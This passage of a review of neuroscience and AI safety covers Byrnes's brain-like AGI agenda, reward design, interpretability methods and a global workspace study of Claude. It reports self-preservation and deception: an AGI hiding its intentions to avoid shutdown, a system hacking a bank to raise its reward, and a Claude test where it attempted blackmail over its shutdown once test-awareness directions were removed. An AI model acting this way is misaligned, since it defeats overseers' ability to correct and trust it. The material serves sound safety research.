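4. If the valence is strongly positive, the thought persists and can control behaviour. If it is strongly negative, the brain drops the thought and the cortex produces another.
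5. The predictors adjust towards the signals that the steering subsystem produced, and the cortex becomes more likely to produce thoughts with positive valence.

The predictors in the second step connect learned ideas to innate circuits. Everyone has the same set of predictors, but each person learns what sets them off. The set includes predictors for goosebumps and for stress. It has none for debt, but the thought of an unpaid bill can still set off the ones for stress.

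Marblestone gives laughter as an example. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when there are mild signs of danger but no real threat, and researchers have found circuits involved in laughter by tickling rats. Peekaboo might create this combination for a baby. As the child grows, a predictor could learn to recognise it in increasingly abstract situations, until an adult laughs at a joke or an awkward remark.

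If Byrnes is right, every desire ultimately depends on an innate drive, including the desires people associate with their better selves. He considers a hunger striker who wants both food and freedom. Byrnes attributes both desires to innate drives, though many people would attribute the hunger to the brainstem and the love of freedom to reason. His reason is that learning to predict the world doesn't by itself make anyone care what happens. He adds that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. He also cites small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, alongside others that control aggression.

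The MuZero example shows that a learning system needs some reward before it will pursue anything, but not how specific the rewards have to be. A love of justice might need an elaborate innate circuit, or it might grow from a few crude social drives and a lot of culture. Byrnes himself doesn't expect drives to match neatly with the words people use for their feelings.

### Why an AGI might not get human drives

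Byrnes sorts the drives that programmers could give a brain-like AGI into three groups:

| Drives | Examples | Would the AGI have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, perhaps attention to human speech | Yes, or it wouldn't work |
| Present in people but not needed for intelligence | Compassion, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger | Only if someone learns how they work and builds them in |
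| Invented by programmers | Increasing a bank balance, designing a better solar cell | Yes, by default |

He puts compassion in the second group because some people with sociopathic traits are highly capable. They understand other people and can answer questions about ethics, but ethics doesn't motivate them. A company could therefore build a capable AGI without working out how the brain produces compassion. The company would probably use a simpler reward such as profit, which would work well until the system found that it could raise its bank balance by hacking the bank.

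Engineers currently deal with bad rewards by switching the system off, changing the reward and retraining. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while. But a system that plans well enough will treat a possible shutdown as an obstacle, and may hide its intentions until nobody can stop it. Developers could therefore produce better and more profitable demonstrations for years without making any progress on the underlying problem.

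### Two routes to safety

Byrnes sees two ways to make a brain-like AGI safe. On the "controlled" route, designers decide what the system should want, for example to design a solar cell without harmful side effects or to do what its supervisor asks. They then use rewards, interpretability and other tools to give it that motive. On the "social-instinct" route, they work out which innate circuits underlie human compassion and morality and build them into the AGI, leaving out undesirable drives such as jealousy if they can. They don't choose particular goals for the system, but would trust it because they understood how its drives develop into values.

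He is somewhat more optimistic about the second route, since people prove that social instincts can produce decent behaviour, and there is no comparable example for controlled AGI. But he recommends work on both, because designers could combine them. He also warns that editing human drives could have unexpected effects. For example, if fairness and jealousy come from the same innate reactions, an AGI without jealousy might not care about fairness.

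A loving upbringing wouldn't replace the right drives. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in their homes, and the animals did not acquire human values. Byrnes doesn't dismiss upbringing, since it does affect what people consider right, but in his 2026 revision he cautions against relying on it. He compares an AGI that keeps learning to a grown child who moves to a distant city and finds that different habits work better there. He expects the AGI's behaviour to eventually depend on its innate drives and its environment, and hardly at all on its early training.

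The reward function is the part designers can choose, and the revision adds "reward function design" to the research programmes that Byrnes recommends. He gives it four stars out of five, or five when the work is aimed directly at alignment. He thinks reinforcement-learning researchers have worked mostly on how to maximise a reward and little on what the reward should be. The few existing ideas include curiosity, extra rewards for partial progress, and methods that infer a reward function from behaviour.

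Byrnes sees a similar gap in neuroscience. To study how rats learn from reward, an experimenter needs only one thing rats like and one they dislike. He says this has led to thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and almost none on what its reward function is. He gives five stars to reverse-engineering human social instincts, and would much prefer that to work on the cortex's learning algorithms, which he considers the most direct path to dangerous AGI. The neuroscience and AI research programmes depend on each other. Even if neuroscientists found the right cells, he thinks AI researchers don't yet have the theory to explain how those cells give rise to moral behaviour.

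### A proposal to map the circuits

Marblestone and Andrew Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, propose to collect some of the missing data. They point out that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. Researchers have used electron microscopes to map pieces of cortex of about a cubic millimetre, but a mouse brain is roughly 500 times larger, and most of the reward circuits are in deep structures outside those pieces.

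One proposal is for the US Congress to fund a five-year project to map the wiring of five whole brains. Two would be from laboratory mice, one male and one female. The others would be from a prairie vole, which forms lasting pair bonds; a tree shrew, which is territorial and more closely related to primates than the others are; and a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies. Researchers could compare the maps to look for circuits the animals share and circuits that differ along with their social behaviour. AI laboratories might then use the results as a reference when designing rewards.

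The project would cost $150 million, with about $50 million for microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million for staff, supplies and computing. That averages $30 million per brain, compared with earlier projections of a billion dollars or more for one mouse. The saving depends on optical methods like those in Mineault and colleagues' roadmap. Technicians expand the tissue so that light microscopes can show fine detail, and use AI to trace the cells. The plan is to finish the male mouse by the end of the second year, label its reward circuits in the third, and add the other three species in the fourth. Payne runs E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops these methods and was set up through Convergent Research. The two know the technology well but also have an interest in seeing it funded.

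A wiring map would narrow the search for reward circuits, but researchers would still need to record from the cells and silence them in living animals to learn what the circuits do. Comparing species would also be difficult, because a vole differs from a mouse in many ways unrelated to pair bonds. With only one vole, researchers couldn't tell which differences belong to the species and which to that animal. If Byrnes is right that the steering circuits are fairly simple and genetically fixed, a map of them should be more informative than a map of the cortex, where so much depends on experience.

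### Human development as evidence

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, draw a different lesson from some of the same premises. In a 2022 essay, *Humans Provide an Untapped Wealth of Evidence About Alignment*, they urge researchers to study how people actually come to have values before theorising about how machines might. Together with Turner's related posts from that year, their argument goes roughly like this:

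1. People are the only general intelligences available to study, and they form values.
2. Genes can't write most of those values into the brain directly, because they can't specify which neurons will represent a friend or a grandmother. (Byrnes makes the same point about debt.)
3. So most values must form as a person learns, with fairly crude innate rewards guiding the process.
4. The process regularly produces concern for things outside a person's own head. Parents care about their children, and not only about the pleasant feelings that children give them.
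5. The process therefore achieves, at least in part, what AI designers are trying to do, which is to use simple training signals to make a learning system care about particular things in the world.
6. Since the process is a form of learning, something like it may work in artificial systems too.

The fourth premise matters because a common fear in AI safety is that a system trained by reward will come to care only about the reward. Most people don't care only about reward. Someone may refuse heroin even when certain it would feel wonderful, because they care about their family and work and expect the drug to change what they care about. Turner and Pope conclude that a learner's values can differ from the reward that trained it, and that this can be a good thing. They also consider childhood a better guide than evolution, another common comparison, to how AI systems form values.

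The evidence for the last premise is the weakest. Children have bodies, depend on adults for years and grow up among others of similar strength. An AI system might share none of these conditions, and nobody knows which of them are necessary for values to form.

Turner and Pope disagree with Byrnes mainly about how much the details of innate rewards matter. If crude rewards and the right experiences are enough, designers could produce good values without knowing much about the hypothalamus. Byrnes's strongest evidence against this is sociopaths, who learn what other people value but don't come to share those values. He attributes this to unusual innate drives. Even if he is right, the missing drives could be simple, so the example doesn't show how closely designers would have to copy human drives.

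### Language models and the agenda's relevance

Byrnes's agenda matters most if advanced AI turns out to be brain-like. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and they may become generally intelligent without resembling the system he describes. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, accepts in Asterisk that Byrnes's model would then offer little insight into AI safety. Byrnes expects advanced AI to be brain-like. He guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI is between 5 and 25 years away, though he says it could come sooner or later.

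Language models are also evidence against his claim that decent behaviour has to start from the right innate drives. They have no counterpart to the hypothalamus, but they usually follow instructions sensibly. If someone asks a model to remove the memory leaks from a program, it will rarely do so by deleting the program. It has learned to imitate people, who do have innate drives, from the text they write.

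Byrnes agrees that imitation may explain much of this good behaviour. He argues that it differs from human imitation because training turns observed text directly into behaviour, whereas a person has to want to copy what they see. But he thinks a system that only imitates can't work things out far beyond what people already know, as human societies did when they invented language and science. In his view, a system that can do this will rely on reinforcement learning and planning, and will lose the protection that imitation gave it. In early 2026 he wrote, for example, that language models were nowhere near able to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

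The company example is evidence about how long models can work alone, but it doesn't show that imitation is what limits them. Original discoveries by language models would be evidence against Byrnes's view, though not decisive, because developers now train these models with rewards as well as text. The growing use of rewards also makes part of his agenda relevant whether or not AI becomes brain-like. Developers who train a language model by reinforcement have to decide what to reward, and Byrnes says that reward-function design matters for any general AI trained this way. The case for studying the hypothalamus depends more on his forecast that AI will become brain-like.

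### Disputes about the anatomy

Many scientists reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes says his opponents include the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who believe that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. His likely supporters include Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, and Jeff Hawkins, who has a similar two-part theory but doesn't share his fear of AGI.

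A reader of *The Short-Term Predictor* pointed out that opossums are born less than two weeks after conception, then climb to their mother's pouch and attach themselves to a teat. They have no time to learn this, and the reader doubted that the brainstem and hypothalamus could manage it alone. Byrnes replied that infant rats still suckle after surgeons remove their cortex, and that following a smell and turning at obstacles may not need a complicated circuit. He called the rat evidence suggestive but not conclusive, since the cortex is only part of what he calls the learning subsystem.

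Marblestone cites a 2023 study in *Nature* that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits Byrnes's theory of how motives form, because a general learning system could be fairly uniform while specialised instincts would need many kinds of cell. But these regions also regulate breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require the same variety even if Byrnes were wrong. Laboratories have also found circuits for loneliness and for mating in the mouse hypothalamus, which is more direct evidence. Marblestone still says the theory's details are far from validated.

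Byrnes has changed many of those details himself. In notes to a 2024 revision, he wrote that he had been confused about a lot of the anatomy in 2022, and he removed a long discussion because much of it was wrong. He dropped one piece of evidence about dopamine after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that it had another explanation.

How much these errors matter depends on what the neuroscience is used for. Byrnes told the same reader that if genes did give the cortex a small head start, his main conclusions would stand, because nearly everything in an adult's cortex would still come from learning. That seems right for his warning about reward functions, which depends only on some division between innate drives and learned ideas. The errors matter more for the social-instinct route, because engineers who wanted to copy compassion would need to know which circuits produce it and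 how. A mistake about the anatomy could lead them to copy the wrong thing.

### What people can show about more powerful minds

Another objection applies to both Byrnes's second route and Turner and Pope's argument. All the evidence about how values form in a general intelligence comes from one species, whose members have broadly similar abilities. No person has ever been able to outthink everyone else combined. People may behave well partly because others can punish them, and a much more capable AI might not have that reason to behave well.

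Turner and Pope can answer that billions of people have grown up with different genes, families, cultures and injuries. This variation could help researchers learn how values form. It is less useful for predicting what happens at higher levels of ability, because another billion people would have much the same abilities.

Byrnes concedes much of this. A social-instinct AGI would not have a human childhood, its designers would probably copy the instincts imperfectly, and it might simulate ten times as many neurons as a person has. Its designers couldn't assume it was safe just because people with the same drives usually are. They would need a theory of how drives and experience combine to form values, detailed enough to apply to a new kind of mind, and he says nobody has written one. He also doesn't know whether greater intelligence would change such a system's motives. He sees no obvious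 connection between intelligence and goodness in people, and gives the examples of the mathematician Emmy Noether, whom he admires for both, and the physicist William Shockley, whom he considers brilliant but contemptible.

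## The case for using neuroscience's methods to interpret AI models

The proposals described so far depend on facts about brains, such as what makes a monkey's vision robust or which circuits produce compassion. The argument for borrowing neuroscience's methods assumes less, namely that the two fields have similar problems. Neuroscientists can observe what an animal does and want to know how a huge network of simple units, which nobody designed, produces that behaviour. Interpretability researchers want to know the same about language models. Neuroscientists have worked on the problem for over a century, so they may have techniques worth borrowing, and they have learned some of the ways those techniques mislead.

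### Four pairs of techniques

The classic way to study a brain cell is to record from it while showing the animal different things. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that fired for a bar at one angle but not at others. Interpretability researchers do much the same when they run millions of images through a network and look at the ones that activate a given neuron most. In both cases the result can be ambiguous, because a neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting the whole head, an ear or a patch of fur.

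Feature visualisation can often settle what a neuron in an artificial network detects. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah points out that whatever appears in the picture is there because it made the neuron fire more. If only an ear appears, the neuron probably detects ears, although the picture also depends on the constraints that researchers add to keep it from looking like static. Nobody can calculate a brain cell's gradient directly, so neuroscientists optimise the image on a digital twin and then show it to the animal. Olah doubts that this is as conclusive, because the image might contain things that excite the twin's neurons but make no difference to the real cell.

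Lesion studies are older still. In 1861 Paul Broca described a patient who understood speech but could say almost nothing, and whose brain turned out to have damage in the left frontal lobe. Ablation can have equally selective effects. Olah cites a 2020 study that made a game-playing agent blind to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Researchers can choose exactly what to ablate, undo it, and repeat it on thousands of inputs, whereas a stroke destroys whatever tissue it reaches and the patient's brain then partly reorganises itself. But both methods show only that a behaviour depends on a part, not what the part does. The behaviour may also fail because the rest of the system is receiving signals unlike any it normally gets. Careful researchers therefore compare the result with the effect of removing other parts of the same size.

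In optogenetics, researchers give chosen brain cells a gene for a light-sensitive protein so that light can switch those cells on or off. Since the experimenter decides when the cells fire, a change in behaviour right after the flash is good evidence that the cells caused it. Activation editing tests for causes in AI models in the same way. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer and $v$ is a direction that may represent a concept, the researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. An edit can change any combination of activations by an exact amount, whereas light usually affects every cell of one genetic type that it reaches. Researchers can also rewrite a model's connections. Olah mentions a 2021 project in which Cammarata and others rebuilt a large part of an image network from scratch and inserted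 it into the model.

The fourth pair concerns information spread over many units. Neuroscientists often treat the activity of a population of cells as a point in a space with one axis per cell, then look for directions along which some variable changes, such as the position an animal is remembering. A feature direction in a language model is the same mathematical object. Researchers in both fields can find one by fitting a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations that predicts a label they supply. Interpretability researchers can measure every neuron in the network, while neuroscientists can usually record only a small sample of the cells in a region. In both fields, a probe can find information that the system contains but never uses, so researchers need to intervene on the direction to confirm that it affects the system's behavior.

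### Why artificial networks are easier to study

Olah says in the same note that he knew hardly anything about neuroscience, but that his job often struck him as much easier than a neuroscientist's. He lists six advantages and a bonus:

- Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, with no noise, and can come back to the same neurons later.
- They know how strong every connection is and whether it excites or inhibits, neither of which a connectome shows.
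- Image networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, which greatly reduces the number of distinct neurons. Human V1 has about 150 million neurons. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have about 1,000 distinct ones, few enough for people to study each of them.
- Feature visualisation helps to separate what causes a neuron to fire from what merely tends to be present when it does.
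- Researchers can easily silence, set or rewrite any part of the network.
- Everyone can study the same network. Olah's collaborators all know a particular neuron in InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas neuroscientists lose access to a cell when the probe comes out or the animal dies.
- As a bonus, the experiments harm no animals, although Olah thinks people should consider whether networks might at some point deserve moral concern themselves.

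Some of these advantages are smaller for today's language models than for the image classifiers Olah studied. A language model also reuses its weights, at every position in the text, but it still has far too many neurons for people to examine one by one. Researchers can study the same network only if they all have access to its weights, and most outsiders don't have the weights of the leading commercial models.

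Brains may be easier to interpret than AI models in a few respects. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that long or widespread computations use energy, which puts pressure on the brain to keep them concentrated. Brain regions also specialise in fairly consistent ways, so a neuroscientist has some idea of what a cell is likely to be doing before recording from it.

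Olah advised researchers to exploit the advantages of studying artificial networks over brains as ruthlessly as possible. Researchers who do so may have little use for methods that neuroscientists invented to cope with noise and missing data. But better access could also make those methods work better than they did on brains. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes using artificial networks to find out which of the methods work at all.

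### Sparse coding, from the visual cortex to language models

Superposition, in which features share neurons, limits what researchers can learn from single neurons. One widely used tool for separating these features developed partly from a theory of the visual cortex.

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to explain why V1 cells respond to edges at particular places and angles. They proposed that the cortex describes each image using as few active cells as it can. To test the idea, they took small patches from photographs of natural scenes and had a program learn a dictionary of patterns, a few of which would add up to any given patch. In the form that is now most common, the program minimises

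$$\|x - Da\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the patch, written as a list of brightness values. Each column of $D$ is one pattern, and $a$ lists how much of each pattern to use. The first term measures how far the rebuilt patch, $Da$, is from the original. The second term is a penalty, equal to the sum of the sizes of the entries in $a$ multiplied by $\lambda$. The patterns have a fixed size because otherwise the program could shrink the penalty by pairing tiny entries with huge patterns. Olshausen and Field gave their program no data from V1, but the patterns it learned looked like short edges at various angles and scales, much like the ones V1 cells prefer.

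A small example shows what the penalty does. Suppose a network stores three features in two neurons, whose activity can go above or below a baseline. Each feature pushes the pair's activity in its own direction, at 0°, 120° or 240°:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The first neuron responds to all three features, so its activity alone doesn't show which of them is present. Suppose the two neurons' activity is (1, 0). The simplest explanation is that only the first feature is active, which gives the code (1, 0, 0). But the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount $c$ to every entry gives a code, $(1+c,\,c,\,c)$, that produces the same activity. When $c$ is 0.5, the code is (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and its entries add up to 2.5. When $c$ is 0, they add up to 1, the lowest possible total, so minimizing the penalty over these codes gives $c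 = 0$.

The penalty also makes the estimate slightly too low. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the full objective is lowest at (0.95, 0, 0), because understating the feature a little lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. A bigger limitation is that the method works only if few features are active at once. If all three were equally active, their effects would cancel out, both neurons would stay at baseline and the program would detect none of the features.

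A sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to the activations of a trained model. Here $x$ is the list of activations at one layer, and the columns of $D$ are feature directions. Olshausen and Field's program had to search for the best code for every patch. A sparse autoencoder instead learns an encoder, which usually allows only positive entries in the code. The encoder calculates the code in one step, so it is fast enough to use on billions of activations.

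The biological interpretation of $a$ didn't carry over to language models. Its entries stand for brain cells in the theory of V1, but in a language model they stand for hidden features that researchers try to recover from the neurons, where the features are mixed together.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. The next year they extracted millions of features from a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. But in March 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

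Researchers still use sparse autoencoders in 2026, but expect less from them. Nanda calls them useful but limited and flawed in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of commentaries that Anthropic commissioned on a study of its Claude models. He expects them to capture more of the important concepts than a tool from that study that needs less compute, but also many more unimportant ones.

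### Looking for a global workspace in Claude

The Anthropic study borrowed global workspace theory from neuroscience. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in the 1980s to explain why people can report and reason about only a small part of what their brains are doing. A person can say what they plan to cook, but not how their muscles are keeping them upright. According to the theory, specialised processes run in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read from.

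Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later worked out how neurons might do this. The workspace has little room, so information competes to enter it. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, brain activity either dies away or spreads widely and sustains itself, in which case the person becomes aware of the stimulus. Neuroscientists call the sudden spread ignition.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something in Claude that does the same job. Since neuroscientists usually take a person's ability to report something as the sign of conscious access, they began by searching for information that the model was in a position to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model goes on to write:

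$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}\left(\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ for one token, and $h_{\text{final}}$ is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The researchers averaged across a thousand texts. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for the word "spider" by 0.3 in one text and 0.1 in another, and lowers it by 0.1 in a third. The average effect is a rise of 0.1. Averaging picks out directions that generally make the model more likely to output a word, rather than ones that happen to produce it in one text.

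The lens gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. These directions outnumber the activations' dimensions, so the same activity has many possible descriptions, as in the three-feature example. Gurnee and colleagues again looked for a sparse description, usually with no more than 25 directions and only positive amounts of each. They call the activations that can be built this way the J-space. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activity at any layer.

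To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained, then exchanged the two amounts and left everything else alone. They used swaps like this to test most of the properties that the theory attributes to a workspace. The results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Property | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
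| Report | The model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and the researchers swap it for another before it answers | The new item was among the five likeliest answers in 88% of trials |
| Control | The model copies a sentence while working out 3² − 2 silently | The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven" |
| Reasoning | The model gives the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, with "spider" swapped for "ant" | In 50 questions of this kind, the answer changed to match the swap 70% of the time |
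| Flexible use | The researchers make one swap, such as France for China, in questions about capitals, languages and continents | The answer matched the swap in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| Selectivity | The model reads a Spanish passage, with "Spanish" swapped for "French" | It said the passage was in French, but continued it in Spanish |

Gurnee and colleagues ran a control to check whether other directions would work just as well. They used another method to find the model's full representation of a concept, then split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part held only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new item among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part.

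They also ran an ablation, removing the ten most active lens directions at each position across a range of layers. The heaviest version reduced performance almost to zero on two-step questions but hardly affected it on multiple-choice tests or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. The ablated model did better on maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

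An experiment modelled on ignition used sentences about travel in which the input for a country's name blended two countries. In the early layers, activity changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, the activity stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The researchers also tested capacity with lists of unrelated words. They found only about six of the words in the J-space at a time, and one or two in any single layer.

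### Uses in safety research

In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that reads a company's emails. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake", the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

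This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it detected a test, which matters to anyone who relies on such tests. Nanda is more cautious about this result, because removing the directions may only stop the model from writing words like "fake", and what it writes affects what it does next.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the theory to design a training method. If the model reasons with the same representations it uses for speech, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to give thoughtful ethical answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and the model had to report on progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions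 for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. In a second test, using role-play, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the equivalent directions reversed only part of the gain.

### Responses to the workspace study

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark. They helped develop global workspace theory, so they have a stake in it, but they also list several ways Claude differs from a brain. Loops between brain areas sustain the contents of the human workspace, while activity in a language model passes through the layers once for each token. They also expect the brain's workspace to have specialized cells with long fibres that reach distant areas, whereas the J-space has no neurons of its own.

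Their most useful contribution was a set of further tests. The first draft of their commentary said nobody had shown ignition in the model, and the experiment with blended countries came afterwards. They also suggested tests that psychologists use to separate deliberate control from automatic responses. Gurnee and colleagues adapted one by giving Claude a passage that implied France without naming it, then asking it either to name the country or to name a different one. When they removed the "France" direction from the early workspace layers, Claude could still name the country, but when asked for a different one, it answered "France" about five times as often. Looking only at the words the lens displayed wouldn't have revealed this difference.

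Another suggestion came from conditioning experiments, in which people seem to need awareness to link two events separated by a pause. The test for Claude used word sequences in which the first word, such as "violin", determined the last, such as "river", with varying numbers of words in between. Early results suggest that removing the J-space makes Claude worse at predicting the last word when the gap is long, but not when the two words are adjacent.

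In their part of the commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness question how much of the theory the study supports. They accept that some of Claude's representations are more available for report and reasoning than others. They are less sure that these representations form a single system with shared rules for entry. They are even less sure that the system matches the original theory, in which a workspace connects separate specialised modules, because nobody has shown that Claude has such modules. They also point out that the J-lens selects directions by their effect on later output, so researchers should expect those directions to be unusually influential.

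The study doesn't settle whether Claude has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something just means having it in the workspace, so they see real signs of consciousness in Claude. Butlin and his co-authors remain very unsure that this kind of access is enough for experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position. *J-Space*, an explainer on the website Hugging Face that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

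Nanda's team tried to replicate the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company. They succeeded on tests involving several languages and spelling mistakes, and had moderate success in getting the model to hold a concept in mind. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. In two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks could be because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is less capable. He is convinced that language models have a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it, but some of the most striking results have so far been shown only in Claude.

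### How much interpretability owes to neuroscience

Neuroscience probably contributed little to interpretability's basic tools. Removing a part to see what stops working is an obvious thing to try on any machine, and Olah's model for the field was software engineering. The J-lens developed from earlier machine-learning tools, especially the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations directly into words. The evidence for a neuroscientific origin is stronger for sparse coding, but statisticians and engineers were developing similar methods in the 1990s for purposes such as choosing variables and compressing signals.

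Neuroscience contributed more to the workspace study, because the researchers used the theory to decide which properties to test together. But they could have found some of the same things without it. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that used the logit lens to find the unstated middle step of a two-step question and changed the answer by editing that step. Nanda had also suspected that something like a workspace existed, for reasons unrelated to the brain. A model that solves a problem in several steps has to keep the intermediate results somewhere, and if many circuits need the same result, storing it in one consistent form is efficient. He adds that the theory seems to have made useful predictions, but that it is easy to read too much into an analogy once the results are known.

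Olah's career shows that someone can become a leading interpretability researcher while knowing little neuroscience. But neuroscience could have influenced the field through colleagues of his who trained in it. Olah thinks neuroscientists still have something to offer, as his appeal at Cosyne showed, and the exchange over the workspace study is some evidence that he is right. Dehaene and Naccache discussed a draft with the Anthropic team for only a few weeks in May and June 2026, and the team came away with new experiments to run.

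## The case for looking elsewhere

A sceptic can admire the workspace study and still think that AI safety should spend its money and people on something else. The argument has four premises:

1. AI has owed less to brain science than many neuroscientists claim, so there is little reason to expect the next important idea to come from there.
2. Brain science moves too slowly to matter before advanced AI arrives.
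3. Its results may make AI more powerful before they make it safer.
4. The same money and people could go to methods that researchers can test directly on current models.

The fourth premise carries most of the weight, because a slow and risky field may still deserve funding if nobody has a better idea.

### What AI took from the brain

Researchers often say that neuroscience has contributed a great deal to AI. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues argued that understanding brains better could be vital to building intelligent machines. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, so the view had some influence. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and many co-authors went further and called neuroscience an essential driver of AI's progress. A recent survey, *The brain as a blueprint* (2025),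 credits breakthroughs in neuroscience with much of the progress in deep learning.

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), Samuel Gershman, who studies the brain at Harvard, checks two of the standard examples against the original papers. He concludes that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but that ideas mostly went from AI to neuroscience.

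His first example is the convolutional network, the kind of image classifier that researchers tried to make more robust with neural recordings from mice and monkeys. It descends from the neocognitron, a 1980 design that Kunihiko Fukushima based on Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex. Yann LeCun and others built the first practical version in 1989 to read handwritten digits.

Reusing the same weights at every position in a picture greatly reduces how many must be learned. A 5-by-5 grid of weights fits into a 28-by-28-pixel picture in 576 places, so training has to learn 25 weights instead of the 14,400 it would need if each place had its own.

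Hubel and Wiesel's cells differed from one another. In their 1959 paper, the patches of the visual field that drove the cells ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across and varied in shape. Some cells responded to only one eye and others to both. In 1974 they reported that the patches get larger away from the centre of gaze. The assumption that the cells are copies of one another, which let these networks be trained with little compute, therefore contradicted the biology from the start. Gershman thinks this departure from biology made the networks work better.

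This argument can be taken too far, since Fukushima did start from the recordings, and an engineer who simplifies a finding still draws on it. But the example doesn't show that a closer copy of the cortex would have been a better design.

The second example is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a prediction when a better-informed one arrives. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed much of the theory, knew the research on animal learning well. They published major papers on conditioning in 1981 and 1990 that drew on largely the same experiments, but only the second uses temporal-difference learning. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, they might have found it in 1981. Between the two papers, they worked out exactly what problem a learner faces when rewards come late. The famous dopamine results came in the 1990s, too late to have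 inspired the method, which owes more to psychology than to neuroscience.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the hardest case for anyone who claims a recent debt. Its central operation is called attention. For each token, the network scores how relevant each available token is, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens:

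$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Attention takes its name from psychology, but the operation came from machine translation. Researchers introduced it in 2014 so that a network could look back at particular words of the original sentence. In 2017 a team at Google built the transformer, a network made almost entirely of attention. Earlier translation networks had read one word at a time, but the transformer could process a whole sentence in parallel, which suited graphics chips. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers as notably unlike brains, since they have no internal dynamics and can't tell time, and predicts that AI will keep moving away from neuroscience.

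The same essay gives an early example of a debt to neuroscience. John von Neumann's 49-page report on the design of the digital computer, written in 1945, cites only one work, a founding paper of computational neuroscience. Gershman doesn't dispute debts of this kind. He lists the first neural networks among the standard examples but sets them aside because he wants to test more specific claims. Every transformer still contains layers of artificial neurons, so neuroscience did contribute something basic to AI, though mostly long ago.

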